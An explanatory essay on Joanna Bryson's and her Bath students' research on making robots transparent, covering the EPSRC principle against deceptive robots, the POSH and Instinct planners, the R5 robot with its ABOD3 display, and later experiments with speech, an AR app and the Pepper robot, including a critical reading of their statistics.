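# Joanna Bryson's research on transparency of robots and AI systems

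## The case for transparent robots and what transparency means (to 2016)

A robot is transparent if people can find out what it is doing, why it is doing it, and that it is a machine. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath until January 2020 and since then professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, argues that robots need to be transparent because people easily mistake them for something else. Two of her doctoral students at Bath applied this argument in working systems. Robert Wortham built a small robot whose control software reports its decisions as it runs, and Andreas Theodorou wrote software that shows those decisions on a screen. In 2016 and 2017 they published several short papers, mostly with Bryson, on what a transparent robot would be and why people should build one.

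### The robot at MIT

Bryson's interest goes back to Cog, a humanoid robot that Rodney Brooks's group was building at the MIT AI Laboratory when she was a doctoral student there in the mid-1990s. In *How Human Should Humanoid Robots Look?*, she recalls that well-educated strangers kept stepping in to tell her about the robot's moral status, although it could do almost nothing. In Eric Molinsky's podcast episode *The Robot Uprising*, she describes the robot as a torso with a head, no arms, and four cameras for eyes, and says visitors told her it would be unethical to unplug it. When she pointed out that it wasn't plugged in, they replied that if she did plug it in, it would be unethical to unplug it then, and she had to explain that it didn't work.

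Someone who worked on the robot told this anecdote years later, and nobody counted the visitors who said nothing. But other people around the project described similar reactions. Brooks told MIT News (1994) that he would know the team had succeeded "when the graduate students feel bad about switching off the robot", so the reaction Bryson considered a mistake was close to his goal. Sherry Turkle, a long-standing critic of the claims of AI research, visited after Cog became able to move its head. In a passage that Brooks quotes in *Flesh Machines*, she admits that she was somewhat embarrassed by how happy she felt when the head turned to follow her, and that she competed with another visitor for its attention.

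Bryson first tried to explain the reaction in a 1990s paper with her friend Philip Kime, *Just Another Artifact*, which they later rewrote as *Just an Artifact* (2011). They argue that people feel obligations towards whatever they identify with. People have long defined themselves by what separates them from other animals, above all language and reason, so a machine that shows a little of either looks like one of us. Bryson and Kime see two dangers in this. People may treat the machine as a member of society and so misjudge what it can do, or they may give its supposed claims too much weight against those of other people. Cog itself fits the explanation rather badly, since its head and torso were enough to produce the reaction even though it had neither language nor reason.

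In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) worries that people may spend their limited time and attention for social life on machines, and that an army or a company could blame a robot for what its own people decided. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own. She later told Molinsky that she regretted the word because people will always associate it with human beings. At the time, she proposed accurate public information as the remedy. A committee she sat on that same year demanded that designers build the information into the robot.

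### The fourth principle

In September 2010 two British research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The group wrote five rules for people who design, build and use robots. The EPSRC put the rules online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues prepared them for formal publication in *Principles of Robotics* (2016).

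The fourth rule states that robots are "manufactured artefacts", that designers should not make them "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and that "their machine nature should be transparent". A second, narrower version for general readers forbids using "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users and does not mention transparency.

The commentary is more permissive than either wording suggests. Boden and colleagues accept that a robot may give the impression of real intelligence, and think this is sometimes desirable, since a robot toy could comfort someone who cannot keep a pet. They fear that a manufacturer will wait until the owner is attached and then announce that the toy has needs that cost money. As a safeguard, they say that anyone who owns or meets a robot should be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it is and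 perhaps what it is for. They considered bar codes and a public register of robots' functions, and they report that this rule was the hardest of the five to phrase.

Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, writes that the research council came to the meeting worried instead that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The academics themselves raised the issue of deception. They were strikingly unanimous, she writes, that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma and people's eagerness to identify with them. Her example of what the rule should prevent is an owner hiring a house sitter so that the robot won't be lonely.

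### The argument, step by step

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016), in *What Does the Robot Think?*, give the reasoning behind the principle in a few paragraphs. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. People form a mental model of anything that seems to act. (A mental model is a person's working idea of what a thing is for, how it works and what it will do next.)
2. They build the model from their experience of humans and other animals.
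3. Models built in this way mislead people about machines.
4. Someone could exploit the people so misled, or they could come to harm.
5. Therefore designers must make the machine's nature visible.

The least disputed of these claims is that people form such models. In *What's that robot thinking?*, a popular article of 2016, Wortham notes that in ordinary speech people say a car does "not want" to start or a toaster "likes" burning toast. *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, a 2007 paper from outside the group on the social and ethical side of robots, also supports the claim. It states that many of the mechanisms people use to read faces, gestures and postures are fast and automatic.

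The origin of these models is less certain. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as thought or feeling, to something that is not human. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016), in *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, offer an evolutionary explanation for it. They suggest that ancestors who took a rustling sound for a predator outlived those who took it for the wind, so people who are unsure now tend to assume an agent, and a hostile one. On this account, non-specialists assume that a robot has human-like motives or borrow a theory from science fiction. The explanation is plausible, but the group did not test it, and science fiction is already a source other than experience of humans and animals. People also do not apply the whole human model to robots. The same paper cites evidence that people do not give robots the moral standing of humans. *Why people judge humans differently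 from machines* (2022) separates perceived agency, the capacity to plan and act, from perceived experience, which includes the capacity to feel afraid, and examines how each affects people's judgements of machines. Someone could credit a robot with plans but no feelings. A safer claim is that people borrow parts of the human model, and that the parts they borrow depend on the robot.

Bryson and Kime use Deep Blue, the chess computer, to illustrate how borrowed models can mislead. People tend to assume that an intelligent system wants power, because people do, but the program contained no representation of power or of human society. The Bath group briefly notes that a model of another mind need not be accurate as long as it predicts behaviour. A driver who believes that the car dislikes cold mornings is wrong about the car but can still predict its behaviour fairly well. The argument therefore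 has to show that people's models lead them to expect or do the wrong thing, not just that the models are false. The best early example the group cites is a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds in an American community hospital, where nurses kept asking whether the robots were supposed to behave as they did and sometimes mistook correct behaviour for an error.

The evidence that misunderstanding robots causes harm is mostly hypothetical. *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) describes an imagined robot that looks after elderly people. A patient who fears it may refuse to use it and miss medication, while another who trusts it too much may keep relying on it after it has failed. Bryson adds a privacy risk, because a family that treats the robot like a pet may forget that it can send what it hears to a company's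 servers. Her real-world example of commercial exploitation is the tamagotchi, an electronic "pet" that its owner had to keep tending. She also concedes that a strong attachment to a robot might do good in some cases, as isolated old people are healthier with a dog. These examples support the claim that misunderstanding can hurt people, which is enough to justify precautions but not to determine how much anyone should give up for them.

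Bryson's last step is to place the duty of transparency on designers, because they decided how the robot looks and what it pursues, and could have decided otherwise. Wortham, in his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, calls making robots transparent a moral responsibility. The weakness of the argument is its assumption that seeing the machine will stop people reacting to it as they do. Turkle reacted to Cog even though she knew exactly what it was. Slashdot's *New Study Finds It's Harder To Turn Off a Robot* relays a report on a German experiment in which 89 volunteers did tasks with Nao, a small humanoid, after hearing that this would improve its learning algorithms. Some refused to switch the robot off when it begged them not to. Even Bryson admitted to Molinsky that her gut response to a video of an engineer poking a humanoid robot with a stick was the same as everyone else's. Transparency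 may correct what people believe about a robot without changing much of what they feel, though it would still be useful if they based their decisions on those beliefs.

### What counts as transparent

The fourth principle sets a goal without saying what a robot must do to meet it. Theodorou and colleagues noted that a manual on a website might satisfy its wording. Some users cannot find, read and understand such a manual. The team therefore reviewed how other researchers had used the word "transparency".

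One use of transparency is to report reliability. In a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who got extra feedback about an automated system's failures learned when they could rely on it. Researchers call this calibrating trust, which means that the person relies on the system within its abilities and knows its limits. Another use is to expose unexpected behaviour, by having the robot alert its user when something is abnormal. Kim and Hinds found that this matters more as a robot becomes more autonomous. But the robot has to detect its own misbehaviour, and Theodorou and colleagues remark that this may just replace one black box with another. They say it still has some value, since a machine can often detect a problem that it can't diagnose.

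Both uses concern exceptional moments. The use that Theodorou and colleagues add is to expose ordinary decision-making, all the time. They define transparency as "an always-available mechanism able to report a system's behaviour, reliability, senses, and goals". A user should be able to ask what the robot can do, what it is trying to achieve, how far it has got and what it is sensing, and should get accurate answers in a form that a human can follow. This is a definition of a mechanism inside the robot, whereas the EPSRC principle is about whether people know they are dealing with a machine. (The IEEE's later standard has its own definition again.)

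The designer of such a mechanism must choose what information to show, at what level of abstraction, and in what form. Theodorou and colleagues cite a field study by Tullio and colleagues in which people without technical training could grasp basic ideas of machine learning but neither understood nor remembered raw sensor information. Developers, however, need sensor readings to find faults. A robot receptionist might show visitors little more than a progress bar, while the operator of a military robot needs as much detail as possible. A swarm of tiny robots may only make sense as a single entity with average values. The type of planner used in the Bath robots can call on parts of its plan thousands of times a minute, too fast for speech, so the group favoured a diagram whose parts light up as the robot uses them. They knew of no study that had compared speech with such a diagram.

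Security and privacy give reasons both for and against transparency. If someone hacks the vision system of an autonomous weapon so that it aims at friendly targets, a live view of the weapon's goals could help trace the attack. But a robot that can report everything it senses also holds a record that hackers, companies or governments might want. Theodorou and colleagues ask developers to secure the data and tell users what the robot collects, but they don't offer a method.

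Transparency is easy to confuse with explainability and verification. Explainability is transparency in a form that people without expert knowledge can use. A complete log of a robot's decisions makes the robot transparent to its programmer but explains nothing to a patient. Verification means showing that a robot behaves safely and as its specification requires. Wortham and colleagues call the need for a good mental model "orthogonal" to verification, since a robot could pass every safety test and still confuse the people around it, or display its decisions perfectly and still be unsafe. More recently, *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) distinguished legible movement, from which an observer can infer the robot's goal, from predictable movement, which matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect.

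### The companion robot

Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, asks whether the principle correctly describes the nature of robots. Bryson had already met roboticists who thought that robots might become more than ordinary machines. She considers that argument settled, because people author every artefact. She adds that if AI ever did change what it means to be a machine, a designer could satisfy the principle by communicating the change.

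Bryson treats as open the objection that some robots work only because people do not understand them. A robot that keeps a lonely person company, for example, may lose its effect once that person understands it. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson raise this objection to their own position in *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, and Wortham and Theodorou (2017) develop it without Bryson in the journal version of the same title. The EPSRC principles call robots tools, but in a care home a robot may be a tool for the nurse and a companion for the patient. People value a companion, they suggest, partly because it has interests of its own and has still chosen them. A machine that openly exists only to provide company has no such interests, so its attention may have no value to the patient. If a companion robot's success is measured by how far its user trusts it, transparency could make it less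 effective.

Bryson treats whether emotional engagement requires deception as a question for experiment. She thinks it unlikely, because people become deeply involved with characters in novels they know are invented. If experiments did show that engagement requires deception, there would be a trade-off to debate. Wortham and Theodorou make a similar point about television, which provides a kind of company even though it has no agency.

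These comparisons work best for people who can suspend disbelief and then resume it. Wortham writes that some care robots serve patients with dementia, and that some vulnerable people believe such machines to be animals or people. Letting users see how a robot works on request is little help to those who do not suspect that it is a machine, and these are the users the principle was supposed to protect. Someone else, perhaps a relative or a nurse, would have to check for them.

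In 2016 the group hypothesized that a robot could be emotionally engaging and openly a machine at the same time. They planned to present a robot's decisions as text, graphics and speech, either on the robot or on a separate device, and hoped to run trials somewhere like a retirement home. They wanted to know whether people would feel more or less bonded to a robot whose workings they could see.

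## Showing a robot's decisions on a screen: the planner, the display and the first experiments (2016–2017)

The Bath group tried showing a robot's decisions visually before trying to explain them in speech. Bryson's earlier work provided a way of writing robot plans that people can read. Before the first experiment, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson predicted in *Why is my robot behaving like that?* (2016) that less technical users would find a blinking diagram of the robot's plan easy to follow.

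### How POSH picks the next action

Bryson developed POSH (Parallel-rooted, Ordered, Slip-stack Hierarchical) action selection in her 2001 doctoral thesis at MIT. A POSH plan is a reactive plan, meaning a fixed, hand-written set of prioritised goals. The robot continually checks its sensors to select its next action from the plan. Bryson's web page *POSH Action Selection* describes this choice as a quick look-up in an existing data structure.

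Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson (2016), in *Instinct*, describe POSH as an improvement on two earlier approaches to robot control. Early robots such as Shakey built a model of the world, worked out a plan and only then moved, so they could not keep up when the world changed quickly. Rodney Brooks, who led the Cog project, designed robots that responded directly to what they sensed. They could cross difficult ground, but they could not stick to one goal or carry out a complex sequence of actions. POSH keeps the quick responses and adds a hierarchy of goals, an idea from research on animal behaviour by Nico Tinbergen and others.

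The top level of the hierarchy consists of drives, each of which is a goal with a priority and a condition that activates it. In their later journal paper, also titled *Instinct*, Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson (2019) write a drive as D = [π, ρ, α, A, v], where π is the priority, ρ the activating condition, α the part of the plan that the drive sets going, A a link to the root of the plan, and v a limit on how often the drive may run.

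A drive may have a competence below it, which is a small plan for reaching one goal. Each step has its own priority, with the goal itself as the top step, and the planner runs the highest-priority step whose precondition holds. A drive may also have an action pattern below it, a short fixed sequence that runs without further checks. The paper's example is an agent that always shouts and raises its hand when it touches something hot. Single actions, such as stopping or turning, form the lowest level.

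The planner runs through the plan several times a second. In each cycle it does the following:

1. It checks the drives' conditions against the sensors.
2. Among the drives whose conditions hold, it picks the one with the highest priority.
3. It follows that drive's branch down to an action and starts or continues it.
4. The action returns "success", "failure" or "in progress".

Only one drive can be active in each cycle. A slow action, such as a turn, immediately returns "in progress", so the planner never waits for it and a more urgent drive can take over before the action finishes.

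### Instinct and the R5 robot

Instinct is Wortham's reactive planner for small robots. It runs on a cheap hobbyist circuit board, an Arduino with 8 kilobytes of working memory. A plan can have up to 255 elements, because the planner stores each element's number in a single byte. Wortham (2016) made the code public in *Instinct Planner*.

Instinct follows POSH closely, with some additions. The planner stores its position in each branch, so it doesn't have to search the whole plan again on every cycle. A drive's priority can change while the robot runs, so a robot might finish other jobs before recharging when its battery is half empty, but recharge first when only 10% is left. Instinct also allows for noisy sensors, so the robot doesn't keep switching between two behaviours when a reading hovers around a threshold. A designer can also group the steps of a competence and require either all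 of them to succeed or just one.

R5 takes its name from the Rover 5, the tracked base on which Wortham built it. It has infrared sensors at its corners, and a moving head that carries an ultrasonic range finder and a passive infrared sensor for detecting body heat. It also has a coloured headlight. Its job is to search a space for people, as a robot might do in a collapsed building or a cold store. The plan has six drives, which Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, list from the highest priority down:

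| Drive | What activates it | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Its priority has risen far enough, an obstacle is close, and R5 is not busy confirming a human | Shuts down for a fixed time to save the battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, for instance because R5 is stuck | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | R5 is moving and its head is not scanning | Starts scanning for obstacles |
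| Detect Human | R5 has travelled a set distance since it last confirmed a human, an obstacle is near ahead, and the heat sensor responds | Moves and flashes coloured lights to get a person to move about in front of it |
| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors pick up a nearby obstacle | Reverses a little and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | R5 is not sleeping | Drives around, slowing and turning for obstacles |

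Sleep is first in the list, but its priority starts very low and rises steadily until R5 has slept. The obstacle condition keeps R5 from falling asleep in the middle of the floor, where someone could trip over it. Moving So Look has a higher priority than most of the plan but rarely needs control, because its condition stops holding as soon as the head is scanning.

### From the planner to the screen

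As it runs, Instinct sends six kinds of report about the elements of the plan. Five give an element's status: execution, success, failure, error or in progress. The sixth, sense, covers sensor checks. R5 sends the reports as text over WiFi to a laptop, where a server program replaces the element numbers with names and saves everything to a log. Each report includes the time in milliseconds since the run started. The planner can run 20 cycles a second with all reports turned on for every element, though the experiments generally used eight.

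ABOD3, Theodorou's program, draws the plan as a tree of labelled boxes. A box flashes when the planner calls that element, glows more strongly the more often the planner has called it recently, and dims over an interval the user sets (Theodorou 2017, *ABOD3*). The program can take live data from the robot or play back a log in sync with a video. Users can hide branches they don't need. For the video experiment, the group hid nearly everything below the drives, so viewers saw little more than the six names in the table lighting up and fading.

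The display also helped the people who built the robot. R5 sometimes drove into an obstacle it should have avoided, and the team could not easily reproduce the fault. When they watched the robot and the live trace together, they soon found that two drives were interfering with each other. This is only one anecdote, but it shows why a developer would want the trace even if the public never saw it.

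### When R5 senses heat

Suppose R5 is driving towards a wall with its head scanning, and someone is standing nearby. The Roam drive is in control. On each cycle the planner checks the other drives and finds that none should take over, because the motors are drawing a normal current, the head is already scanning, the corners are clear, and Sleep's priority is still low. When the heat sensor responds, all the conditions for Detect Human hold, because R5 is already near enough to the wall and has travelled far enough since it last confirmed a human.

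The plan stays the same. Roam's condition still holds, since R5 is awake, but Detect Human has a higher priority. On the next cycle, about an eighth of a second later, the planner switches to the Detect Human branch and starts its first action. Roam can't run until Detect Human finishes or Detect Human's conditions fail.

The log lists sense reports for the heat and distance checks first, then execution reports for Detect Human and the elements under it. Movements that last longer than one cycle produce several in-progress reports and then a success or a failure. On the display, the Detect Human box flashes and starts to glow while the Roam box dims. Both may glow briefly, because the glow shows recent calls as well as current ones.

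Someone without the display sees a small tracked robot approach a wall, flash its lights, wiggle and drive away. Wortham describes the routine in similar terms in *How to design trustworthy robot butlers*, published in The Conversation. The onlooker cannot see that heat triggered the routine. Because Detect Human requires an obstacle ahead, R5 will often perform the routine next to an object, and an onlooker could easily think the object prompted it.

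### The two experiments

The 2017 paper reports two experiments, one online with a video of R5 and one held live at a science centre. Wortham and colleagues had already published the online results in 2016, in *What Does the Robot Think?*, as a preliminary study with the same 45 people and the same scores. The three published sets of results therefore come from two experiments.

For the online experiment, the researchers first emailed participants to ask about their age, gender, education and experience with computers and robots. They then formed two groups that were as similar as possible, giving priority to the number of programmers and the balance of men and women. Both groups watched about five minutes of video of R5 moving around a pen and interacting with a researcher, filmed from both ends of the pen and from a camera on the robot. One group of 22 saw only this video, while the other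 23 participants also saw ABOD3's display, synchronized with the robot, without explanation.

Everyone then answered ten questions. Four were open-ended and asked what the robot's task was, why it stopped every so often, why its lights flashed and what the person in the pen was doing. One researcher, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored each answer 0 for inaccurate or missing, 1 for partly accurate and 2 for accurate. The total measured mental model accuracy, meaning how closely a person's account of the robot matched its real goals and behaviour. The researchers dropped the question about stopping because many people thought it referred to R5's brief pauses to scan rather than to Sleep, which left three questions and a maximum score of 6.

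The live experiment ran for three days at the At-Bristol science centre. Visitors sat by the pen and watched R5 for at least three minutes before filling in the same questionnaire on paper. A large monitor at the front of the pen showed the live display during some periods and was off during others. The results cover 55 adults, 28 without the display and 27 with it.

| | Video, no display | Video, display | Live, no display | Live, display |
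|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy (standard deviation) | 1.86 (1.42) | 3.39 (2.08) | 1.89 (1.40) | 3.52 (2.10) |
| Said they understood the robot's aim | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Mean rating of its intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

In both experiments, people who saw the display scored about a point and a half higher on accuracy than those who did not. A difference at least this large would be unlikely if the display had no effect (p = 0.0065 for the video and p = 0.0013 for the live robot). The reported figures give a Cohen's d (the difference between the means divided by the pooled standard deviation) of 0.86 for the video and 0.92 for the live robot, which are large effects by the usual convention. If scores were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen person who saw the display would have nearly a three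 in four chance of outscoring a randomly chosen person who did not.

The preliminary paper gives a smaller value, d = 0.53. This seems to be a mistake, since 0.53 is the standard error of the difference between the means. The "d" it gives for the intelligence ratings also matches a standard error.

With so few people, the size of the gain is uncertain. The same figures give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.6 points for the video and 0.7 to 2.6 for the live robot. The gain was nearly the same in both settings, which supports the result, although both experiments used the same robot, plan and display.

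The maximum score in the live experiment is also unclear. For At-Bristol the researchers reworded the question about stopping, adding "when all its lights go out", and six people answered it correctly. The paper states that the analysis includes this question. With four questions worth two points each, the maximum would be 8, but the table of live results gives the range as 0 to 6. Either the researchers left the fourth question out of the total or the table has the wrong maximum. Wortham writes in his thesis that accuracy never exceeded 59% in his experiments. The best group's average of 3.52 is 59% of 6, so he apparently took 6 as the maximum. If the maximum was 8, that group averaged 44%. The comparison between the groups holds in either case, as long as he marked both on the same scale.

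### Wrong guesses that survived the display

Even with the display, the average score was far below the maximum. Scores also varied more among people who saw the display than among those who did not, which suggests that some made good use of it and others made very little use of it.

The preliminary paper quotes several people with STEM degrees who had seen the display and still misread the robot. One thought it was making a 3D map and might be about to throw something into a bucket in the pen. Another suggested it was trying to find an abstract picture on the wall and complete it. In his article for The Conversation, Wortham attributes guesses about the bucket and the picture to the group without the display, so presumably both groups made them. The 2017 paper suggests that people without an accurate model build a plausible story from objects in the room and what they already know about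 robots.

The display failed most clearly with the Sleep drive. ABOD3 highlighted the drive each time R5 sat still with its lights off, but only one of the 23 people who saw this in the video gave sleep as the reason it stopped. The ambiguous question explains some of this, but a highlighted, legible label was still not enough to make people connect the word with what the robot was doing.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Gebellí, Lemaignan and colleagues (2025) distinguish objective understanding, usually measured as the accuracy of a person's mental model, from subjective understanding, which people rate themselves. In the video experiment, 68% of those without the display said they understood what R5 was trying to do, though their average score was under a third of the maximum. The display raised their accuracy but hardly changed that percentage. At the science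 centre it raised both, and the share of people who said they understood rose from 50% to 89%, a difference chance would not readily explain (p = 0.0011).

### Labels, time slots and marking

The display gave people a set of English labels and a live signal of which one was active. Someone who reads "Detect Human" next to a robot can work out most of its task, even if the box never lights up. A third group given a plain list of the six drives would have helped separate the effect of the labels from that of the live signal, but neither experiment had one. At the science centre, people could also keep watching the screen while they wrote, so some may have copied their answers from it. That would be fine if the display is meant to be available whenever someone needs it, but it is weaker evidence that people had formed a mental model they could use without the screen.

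The labels also describe what the designer intended, which is not always what the robot can do. Detect Human responds to anything warm that moves, so according to the paper an animal would also trigger it. A viewer who wrote that R5 was looking for people would have described its goal correctly but overestimated what it could sense.

In the live experiment, unlike the video experiment, whether visitors saw the display depended on when they came, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The 27 visitors who saw the display were younger on average than the 28 who did not (40 against 48), and more of them had a science or technology degree (nine against five). The paper describes the groups as well balanced, and differences of this size are unlikely to account for the whole effect, but they probably made the display look more effective than it was. The researchers interacting with R5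 could presumably also tell whether the monitor was on.

Marking by someone who does not know the groups is a good precaution, though an answer that used wording from the screen would have revealed its writer's group. With only one marker, nobody could check whether another would have given the same scores. The researchers chose a coarse scale because they wanted to detect a general improvement rather than fine differences.

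Another limitation is that the argument for transparency depends on people expecting or doing the wrong thing, but in the questionnaire people described R5 and did not predict its next move or decide whether to rely on it. Better descriptions probably lead to better predictions, but the experiments did not test this.

### More "thinking", no more intelligence

In the video experiment, 15 of the 23 people with the display said the robot was thinking, compared with 8 of the 22 without it (p = 0.050), while the two groups rated its intelligence about the same. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people who could see the robot's workings would use fewer human terms for it. The paper's explanation is that most people assume getting around a room is easy, and that the number of steps involved surprised the participants.

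This result is much less secure than the one for accuracy. If one person in the display group had answered no instead of yes, it would have missed the usual threshold for significance. At the science centre, the difference went in the same direction but was small (p = 0.50). In an article written before the live experiment, Wortham said that viewers with the display were "twice as sure" the robot was thinking, but viewers could only answer yes or no, so their answers did not measure how sure they were.

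Even if the effect is real, the display may not have made people anthropomorphise the robot more. The questionnaire did not define "thinking", so someone who had just watched a program choose between goals several times a second might reasonably call that thinking without believing that the robot has a mind. But a box labelled "Sleep" could also encourage people to compare the robot to an animal. Follow-up questions about what people meant could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

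Wortham found the result encouraging for the group's hypothesis that an openly mechanical robot can still engage people. Participants' answers about their feelings are more direct evidence. People who watched the video reported hardly any emotion beyond curiosity. People at the science centre reported more emotion, and those who saw the display reported being happy (12 against 5) and excited (10 against 5) more often than those who did not. The overall difference in reported emotion between the live groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). There was no sign that seeing R5's decisions put people off, at least during a few minutes with a robot that nobody depended on for company.

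## Later experiments with speech, appearance and humanoid robots (from 2017)

ABOD3 helps only people who have a screen and can watch it. In 2017 Wortham tried giving a robot a voice instead, and also tested whether a robot's appearance changes how well people understand it. Other members of the Bath group put the display on a phone. Bryson later studied transparency using Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest.

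### The muttering robot

In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had a robot speak its choices of behaviour aloud as it operated. Bryson was not a co-author.

Speech can convey much less information than a screen. The planner reports events far faster than a robot can say them, so a speaking robot has to leave most of them out. It also has to avoid repeating itself, because a drive such as Roam can stay in control for a long time, and announcing it on every cycle would leave no time for anything else. The obvious events to announce are changes, such as when Detect Human takes over from Roam. A person who misses an announcement can't go back to it, whereas ABOD3's boxes keep glowing for a while.

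Even so, people understood the speaking robot significantly better, and Wortham and Rogers describe the gain as comparable to the one from the display. Speech had no significant effect on people's emotions, though it may have made them feel slightly more positive about the robot. Speech and the display were tested in separate experiments, so the comparison doesn't show which would work better for the same people. A later book chapter, *Transparency using audio* (2020), describes the investigation in almost the same words, so it probably reports the same experiment.

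Wortham and Rogers suggest speech for situations where a display is impractical or impossible. Speech can help blind people and people who have to keep their eyes on something else. A screen is better in a noisy factory or on a ward where patients are asleep. With speech, everyone within earshot can also hear what the robot is doing, which its owner may not want.

In his thesis, Wortham also reports that speech made people who watched the robot on video much more confident that they understood it. He wonders whether talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones. Accuracy improved with speech but stayed well below the maximum, so people could be confident in a mistaken understanding.

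### The bee-like cover

For the appearance experiment, Wortham fitted the robot with a simple bee-like cover and compared it with a very similar robot that looked like a machine. The two behaved almost identically, but people found the bee-like robot more intelligent and likeable, and described it more accurately. However, the transparency measures improved the accuracy of people's descriptions less for the bee-like robot.

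Wortham suggests that people may watch an animal-like robot more closely, which helps them work out what it is doing but leaves less attention for the transparency measures. Another possible explanation is that people who had learned more from watching the robot had less left to learn from the display, although their accuracy was so far below the maximum that they could still have learned a good deal.

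The result is a problem for Bryson's original argument, which assumes that ideas borrowed from animals mislead people about robots. A bee costume should encourage people to apply more of these ideas, yet their descriptions of the robot improved. But people also judged the covered robot more intelligent when its behaviour had hardly changed, which is the kind of mistake she worries about. The cover may have helped people tell what the robot was doing while making them worse at judging what it was capable of. A questionnaire about goals and behaviour measures only the first effect.

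### A display on a phone

Alexandros Rotsidis worked with Wortham, Theodorou, Bryson and other colleagues on ABOD3-AR, a version of the display for Android phones that uses augmented reality (AR), adding computer graphics to a live camera picture. The user points the phone at R5 and draws a yellow rectangle around it. The app then follows that part of the picture and draws the robot's plan beside it. Because the screen is small, the app at first shows only the drives, each with its priority number. Tapping a drive opens the branch below it and hides the others. A server passes on R5's reports, so several people can watch the same robot on their own phones.

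The group tested the app over five days in an open public space at the University of Bath, as Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham (2019), in *Robots That Make Sense*, describe. Forty-five people watched R5 for at least three minutes and then rated it on pairs of opposites, from 1 to 5. The method section assigns the app to Group 1, but the discussion of the results treats Group 2 as the app users. The second reading is more likely, because people in Group 2 wrote answers such as "trying to detect humans", which match the labels on the display. On that reading, the main results were:

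| | Without the app | With the app | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead (1) to alive (5) | 2.39 | 3.27 | 0.01 |
| Stagnant to lively | 3.30 | 4.14 | 0.002 |
| Unfriendly to friendly | 3.17 | 3.77 | 0.041 |
| Mechanical to organic | 1.91 | 1.45 | 0.158 |
| Artificial to lifelike | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.995 |
| Unintelligent to intelligent | 3.17 | 3.14 | 0.922 |
| Said the robot was thinking | 11 of 21 | 10 of 20 | 0.88 |
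| Would trust a robot like this at home | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0.038 |

The paper reports eleven rating scales, and with that many comparisons one or two small differences could easily be due to chance. Only the difference in liveliness is large enough to remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. (The paper prints p = 0.02 for liveliness, but its t value of 3.371 corresponds to p = 0.002.) The group's convincing explanation for this difference is that R5 keeps choosing between actions even while it sits still, and the app lets people see this.

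The result on trust is weaker than it looks. Fisher's exact test, which makes no large-sample approximation, gives p = 0.08 for the same answers. The group suggests that the app eased worries about privacy by letting people see that R5 had no recording equipment. But one app user answered that the robot was "occasionally taking pictures".

The main hypothesis was that people with the app would form more accurate mental models. As evidence, the paper quotes selected answers from each group, and the app users' answers look better on the whole. But it gives no accuracy scores like those Wortham used in 2017, so there is no way to tell whether a phone works as well as a large monitor.

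### The car that gives its reasons

R5's displays show decisions as they happen. Theodorou's 2019 doctoral thesis, *AI Governance Through a Transparency Lens*, describes an experiment on explanations given after the event. Participants in virtual reality were passengers in a car that had to crash into one of two human-looking characters. One group had a human driver, another had a self-driving car that gave no explanation, and a third had a self-driving car that afterwards reported which of the characters' features, such as their demographic background, had influenced its choice.

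People who heard the reasons saw the car as significantly more mechanical and more utilitarian. Theodorou also reports signs that people find it harder to forgive a machine-like system than a human or a more humanlike machine. If so, a company that wants its customers' forgiveness would have a reason to hide its cars' reasoning.

The explanation itself may account for much of this. The car reported choosing whom to hit by demographic background, which many people would find repugnant whatever they think about machines in general. Separating the effect of openness from the effect of the reason given would require a car that was equally open but had a more acceptable reason, such as that braking in one direction gave a better chance of avoiding both people. Theodorou instead draws a lesson about method. Researchers have asked large numbers of people online, in writing, whom a car should save,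 and he warns against building such answers into real vehicles.

### Pepper and the AXA project

R5 looks like a machine even when its plan is not displayed, so a humanoid robot is a harder test. An award from the insurer AXA's research fund allowed Bryson to try one, called Pepper. In the AXA Foundation's *AI : how human should humanoid robots look?*, she describes seeking a compromise in which people would know explicitly that Pepper was a robot but feel implicitly that someone was in the room. The first experiment was to test whether a live view of the robot's goals helps people understand how it works. Others would use ordinary psychology experiments to see how people behave with a robot present. The 2019 paper on ABOD3-AR, which Bryson co-wrote, argues that a humanoid appearance will always deceive people at the implicit level, so the question is what explicit knowledge can still change.

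The pilot came out five years later as *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues, 2024), with Bryson as the last author. The researchers had people interact with Pepper and evaluate it, to test whether showing the robot's goals and behaviour changed how intelligent and humanlike it seemed, and how much agency people attributed to it. Pepper ran on a POSH plan, like the robots at Bath. The researchers tentatively found that people may attribute more agency to the robot when they can see its goals.

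Mellmann and colleagues present this as preliminary, and a pilot can't support much more. A pilot is mainly useful for testing the procedure before a larger experiment. With ten people in each of two groups, for example, a real difference of half a standard deviation would reach significance less than one time in five. With three independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant by accident is about 14%. The pilot also measured only people's impressions of Pepper, so it doesn't show whether they understood the robot any better, which was the first question of the AXA project.

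### Does a display suggest a mind?

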